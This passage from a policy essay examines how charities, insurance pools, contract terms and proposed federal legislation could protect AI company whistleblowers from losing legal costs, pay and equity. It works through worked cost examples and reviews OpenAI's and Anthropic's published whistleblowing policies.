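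An employer can accuse almost any whistleblower of mishandling information. If an accusation were enough to end a grant, companies could decide whom the fund supports. The fund should stop paying only when its reviewing lawyer concludes that the person probably obtained the material illegally. It could still pay for a few hours of advice in doubtful cases, since someone who has wrongly taken files badly needs a lawyer, and good advice may stop them from spreading the files further.

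### Whether well-paid staff need a fund

Many AI company employees can easily afford a lawyer. A $2,100 consultation costs less than the average Anthropic employee earns in two days, excluding stock. A donor might reasonably ask why charity should cover these employees' legal bills.

Many insiders aren't rich, or can't access their wealth when they need it. If Kokotajlo had lost his OpenAI equity, a $75,000 legal bill would have taken about a fifth of what his family had left, and a $1 million lawsuit would have cost nearly three times what they had.

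Even wealthy insiders may struggle to find the right lawyer quickly. An engineer who has never hired one may not know which firms work for AI companies or who understands both trade secrets and whistleblower law. Helping people find a lawyer is cheap, so a fund can offer this to everyone. Asking about people's finances before a first conversation would deter some of them and create another record for a company to subpoena.

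Financial need matters more for large grants, because paying $1 million to defend someone with $20 million in the bank would leave less for people who have no other way to get a lawyer. LASST doesn't require whistleblowers to show financial need, while The Signals Network considers their assets. Considering assets seems better for expensive lawsuits, provided the fund ignores shares that the person can't sell or might lose in the dispute.

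### Cases helped and disclosures caused

AIWI says the organizations in its guide have supported well-known whistleblowers, including Peiter Zatko of Twitter and Mark MacGann of Uber. This is good evidence that the organizations can handle difficult cases, but not that either man would have stayed silent without them. AIWI also credits whistleblowers with changes at AI companies, such as better filters on Microsoft's image generator after the engineer Shane Jones exposed its flaws. But it doesn't say a fund made his disclosure possible.

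The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers since 2017, and its fund has helped "dozens" of people a year, according to AIWI's profile. That count doesn't show how many made a disclosure, or how many would have kept quiet without the money.

Suppose 12 of the invented fund's 60 consultations led to a disclosure in an ordinary year, and three of those 12 people would otherwise have kept quiet. The fund would have spent about $67,000 for each disclosure it helped with but $267,000 for each one it caused. It could estimate how many it caused by asking people at intake what they planned to do and asking again a few months later, though some would exaggerate the fund's influence out of gratitude. It shouldn't count every client who stays quiet as a failure, because a good lawyer will sometimes find that a concern is mistaken or that a manager can fix the problem.

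A fund also has to keep reminding AI company staff that it exists, since the extra tips that followed OSHA's press releases stopped after about six months. Staff may be afraid to attend a fund's event or search for it on a work computer, so former colleagues are probably the best messengers because they can mention it in private. These former colleagues need to know which funds are open, since an employee who looked up LASST's fund and found it marked "Inactive" might well give up without calling anyone.

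## Protecting or replacing lost pay and equity

Even if a defense fund paid every legal bill, the researcher in the earlier example would still face 96% of the expected cost, because most of that cost is lost shares and pay. A lawsuit might not recover canceled shares, or unvested shares an employee loses when fired, because a court may treat their value as speculative, especially if the company is private.

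Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data showing that Anthropic's engineers have a median pay of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. They warn against remedies that cover only 20% to 30% of the harm. Doubling the researcher's $600,000 of lost earnings would fall within that range, replacing about 26% of the $4.6 million at risk.

### Protecting shares by contract

An employer can prevent much of the loss by promising in the equity agreement, before any dispute, not to cancel vested shares or buy them back cheaply because of anything the holder says. The agreement should also bar the company from changing that term without the holder's consent. Agreeing to this costs nothing to a company that doesn't plan to take back shares, and a new hire sought by several companies is in a good position to ask for it.

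Public statements are weaker than contract terms, because new managers could reverse a policy much more easily than they could rewrite thousands of signed agreements. Statements can also have exceptions. AIWI reports that OpenAI released former employees from their promises not to criticize the company, except where the agreement was mutual. Anthropic dropped its non-disparagement terms and said it wouldn't enforce old ones against employees raising safety concerns. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity.

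A ban on clawbacks doesn't protect unvested shares, but the contract could let them keep vesting until a court or arbitrator decides the dispute. If the researcher's $4 million vested evenly over four years and the case took three, $3 million would have vested by the end. A company would object to giving shares to someone it believes stole its secrets, so an independent agent could hold them until the case ended. The researcher couldn't spend the money during the case, but wouldn't lose it by being out of work.

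Former employees of private companies also need equal access to tender offers. Vox reported that OpenAI threatened to deny this access to one former employee. These sales can be very large. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion. A fair term would give former employees the same price, limits and paperwork as current staff. The company could still choose not to hold a sale, but then its current staff couldn't sell either.

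### Whether the federal bill already covers equity

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* does not mention shares, but some of its wording is broad. It bans discrimination "in any other manner" against current and former employees, including in the terms of "post-employment". Besides reinstatement and double back pay, it allows "any other appropriate remedy", which could include an order to return canceled shares. The table applies this wording to five situations.

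| What the company does | Likely result under the bill |
| --- | --- |
| Cancels a former employee's vested shares because they reported a danger to a regulator | Retaliation, and a court could order the shares returned |
| Shuts that person out of a tender offer for the same reason | Probably retaliation, but the loss is hard to value |
| Fires an employee for the report, so that unvested shares disappear | The firing is retaliation, but double back pay may not include the shares |
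| Tells everyone who leaves to promise silence or lose their shares | Probably not retaliation, because most of them haven't reported anything |
| Cancels shares because the holder criticized the company in public | Not covered, because the bill doesn't protect public disclosure |

Two proposals from 2026 would make the wording clearer. Sayidali and colleagues propose a sentence naming equity clawbacks as a form of unlawful retaliation. This would settle the first situation and, if worded broadly, could settle the second. Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the research group CARMA, would define back pay to include "equity or equity-like compensation", which addresses the third.

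Under the second proposal, the $3 million of shares that would have vested by the end of a three-year case would count as back pay and be doubled to $6 million. The last $1 million would vest after the judgment, so it might not count. Gitau and colleagues also suggest accelerated vesting, which could recover that $1 million by making the remaining shares vest at once. Neither proposal includes a rule for which day's share price a court should use. A judge could avoid that problem by ordering the company to hand over the shares themselves.

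Neither change would stop the threats OpenAI made in 2024, which match the last two rows of the table. For the exit agreements, Gitau and colleagues propose a ban, modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, on contracts that discourage protected reports. Congress would also have to protect some public disclosures, or someone like Kokotajlo could still lose his shares for criticizing the company publicly.

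The EU's whistleblower directive is clearer because it lists financial loss among the forms of retaliation it bans. The ban should cover canceled shares, though a court would still have to value them.

### What companies promise in their own policies

OpenAI (2026) has published its full policy on raising concerns. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic has published only the part of its policy that covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing serious AI risks. The table describes OpenAI as of January 2026 and the other companies as of December 2025.

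| Company | What it has published | Who enforces the policy | Mention of equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Full policy | OpenAI, which can discipline or dismiss staff who retaliate | None in its definition of retaliation |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports | None in AIWI's summary |
| Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral | Fragments or nothing | The companies themselves | Unknown |

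In each case the company enforces its own promise. AIWI explains that an internal policy creates legal rights only if it says so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. AIWI's *AI Companies* therefore asks employers to state that their policies create "individually enforceable rights". Without that statement, an employee mostly has to rely on laws such as California's section 1102.5, but can use the policy as evidence of how the company said it would behave.

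OpenAI's policy defines retaliation fairly broadly, including attempts to fire or demote someone, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which a manager could use to explain a smaller share grant. Staff can report to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. The policy treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. The review of a safety concern is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it isn't a formal investigation.

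The promise about outside reports names regulators, law enforcement and legislators, but not outside safety researchers. The policy also lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. These rules may have played a part in the October dismissals. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports that, according to Balesni, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Two days before the firings, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a moral commitment doesn't give a dismissed researcher grounds to sue.

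Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the company's president. It also commits Anthropic to internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy. AIWI welcomed this but couldn't yet tell how the policy relates to Anthropic's unpublished rules on other misconduct.

The other companies' staff may have good protections that outsiders can't see. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025)). When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, an unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

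### Income during a dispute

The most valuable interim help is a court order that makes the employer take the person back until the case ends. Gitau and colleagues base their reasonable-cause proposal on a California rule that lets the state's Labor Commissioner seek such an order. Federal mine-safety law goes further and reinstates miners during the case unless their complaint is frivolous.

An AI company wouldn't want someone it had just fired to have access to its models. A judge could instead order the company to keep paying the person and let their shares vest, without letting them return to work. This could protect the researcher's $4 million without anyone raising money to replace it.

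The federal bill may already offer some interim relief. It borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law that requires the Labor Department to order reinstatement when it finds reasonable cause, even if the employer objects. However, the bill lists reinstatement as a remedy for someone "prevailing", so an employer could argue that the person must win first. In 2006, a federal appeals court refused to enforce an early reinstatement order under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same procedure.

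Without such an order, insiders need another source of money. Psst.org and The Signals Network pay living costs during a dispute, but usually only for a short time, which may be enough for people who find work quickly. William Saunders, who left OpenAI and testified to the Senate about AI oversight, now works at Anthropic, according to AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees*. His success is well known, but people who are still looking for work get less attention.

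A university or research charity could offer the person a salaried fellowship, which would provide colleagues, health insurance and something to put on a résumé. Unlike a grant, a fellowship could also help foreign staff, because the host could sponsor their visa. For the common H-1B visa, the host would generally have to act within 60 days after the job ends.

But a fellowship salary can reduce what the old employer owes. Suppose the researcher lost $275,000 a year in cash pay and took a fellowship paying $150,000. A court would count only $125,000 of lost pay for that year. If it doubled that amount, the award would be $250,000 instead of $550,000, so the $150,000 the charity spent would save the company $300,000.

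A loan against a future award doesn't count as earnings. A charity might lend $100,000 and ask for the same sum back only if the borrower wins. If the chance of winning is 40%, the charity would expect to recover $40,000, so the loan would cost it $60,000 on average. The borrower would owe far less than on an investor's advance that required triple repayment. But if the danger didn't involve a violation of the law and the person has no claim, the loan is really a grant. Ethics rules in most states stop lawyers from lending clients money for rent and food, though California allows it if the client promises in writing to repay.

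### What a charity can afford

Suppose a charity raises $3 million a year to replace lost pay and equity. The researcher's cash pay is again $275,000, roughly the middle of the range that Gitau and colleagues' figures imply. The last column shows how much a reliable promise to pay after retaliation would cut each person's expected cost of reporting.

| What the charity replaces | Cost per person | People it can help each year | Cut in expected cost |
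| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The contractor's lost earnings | $60,000 | 50 | 24% |
| A year of the researcher's cash pay | $275,000 | 10 | 6% |
| The researcher's shares | $4 million | None | 84% |

The charity would need 16 months of donations to replace one researcher's shares. Promising to replace a number of shares, instead of a fixed sum, would be even riskier, because the charity would owe $6 million if the share price rose by half.

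Living-cost money can do much more for the contractor. Together with a defense fund that paid the $75,000 of legal fees, it would remove the contractor's entire expected cost. It may still help the researcher hold out for a better settlement, but it probably won't determine whether the researcher reports. A charity that wants to help people with large unvested grants might do better to campaign for the changes to the federal bill or pay lawyers to negotiate these people's equity agreements.

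### Insurance paid for by staff

AI company employees could insure one another's shares, since many of them can afford a substantial premium. Suppose 2,000 people at several companies joined a pool that paid $4 million to any member who lost that much through retaliation. If four members a year had valid claims, the payouts would total $16 million, or $8,000 per member, which is about 3% of the researcher's cash pay.

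The pool might not attract 2,000 people, because employees who expect to stay quiet have much less reason to join than those planning to report a problem. If only 200 joined and they included all four claimants, the premium would be $80,000. A one-year waiting period would discourage people from joining just before a report, but it could also lead them to delay a warning. Donors could subsidize the premium to attract more members.

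The number of claims would also vary from year to year. Even if claims were unrelated, the pool would have about a 5% chance of receiving eight or more in a year, which would cost at least $32 million. In practice, claims would be related because one company might fire several people at once. The pool would need a large reserve or a bigger insurer to share the risk, and it would probably need an insurance license. An insurer willing to share the risk could be hard to find, since insurers refused to cover the Midas Project.

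The pool would also have to decide whether a dismissal was retaliation. Waiting for a court to rule would leave members without money for years. A panel of retired judges could decide sooner, using the reasonable-cause test that Gitau and colleagues propose for interim reinstatement. If a court later ruled for the company, the pool might have to let the member keep the money, since members would hesitate to rely on payments they might have to return. The pool should also keep its membership list secret from employers, who could otherwise treat joining as a sign that someone was about to report.

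### Objections to paying insiders

Critics may say the charity is buying testimony. Federal law makes it a crime to pay a witness for what they say in court, though it allows reasonable expenses and compensation for time spent attending. A charity should set each grant by a published formula based on lost income, and keep paying whether the person testifies, stays silent or changes their account. It shouldn't pay a bonus if the company loses. These rules make the grants easier to defend, but critics may still accuse the charity.

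Payment could also attract people who were leaving anyway. An employee with a new job lined up might send a worried email in their last week, then claim they lost their job in retaliation. The charity can ask for a dated report made before the person gave notice, and for some evidence linking the report to the dismissal. It can also cap grants at, say, $10,000 a month, which is less than half of the researcher's cash pay. The evidence requirements would exclude someone like Coxon, who resigned without suffering retaliation, and could miss people whose managers slowly pushed them out.

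Even a proper grant can make a witness less credible. The company's lawyers will probably learn about the grant and ask the witness about it in front of a jury. The witness's lawyer can reply that the company's own witnesses receive salaries and shares from the company. Disclosing the grant early also helps, because jurors may be more suspicious of a payment that the other side reveals. An insider with enough savings might still be wise to refuse the money, but someone who can't pay the rent without it could have to drop the case.
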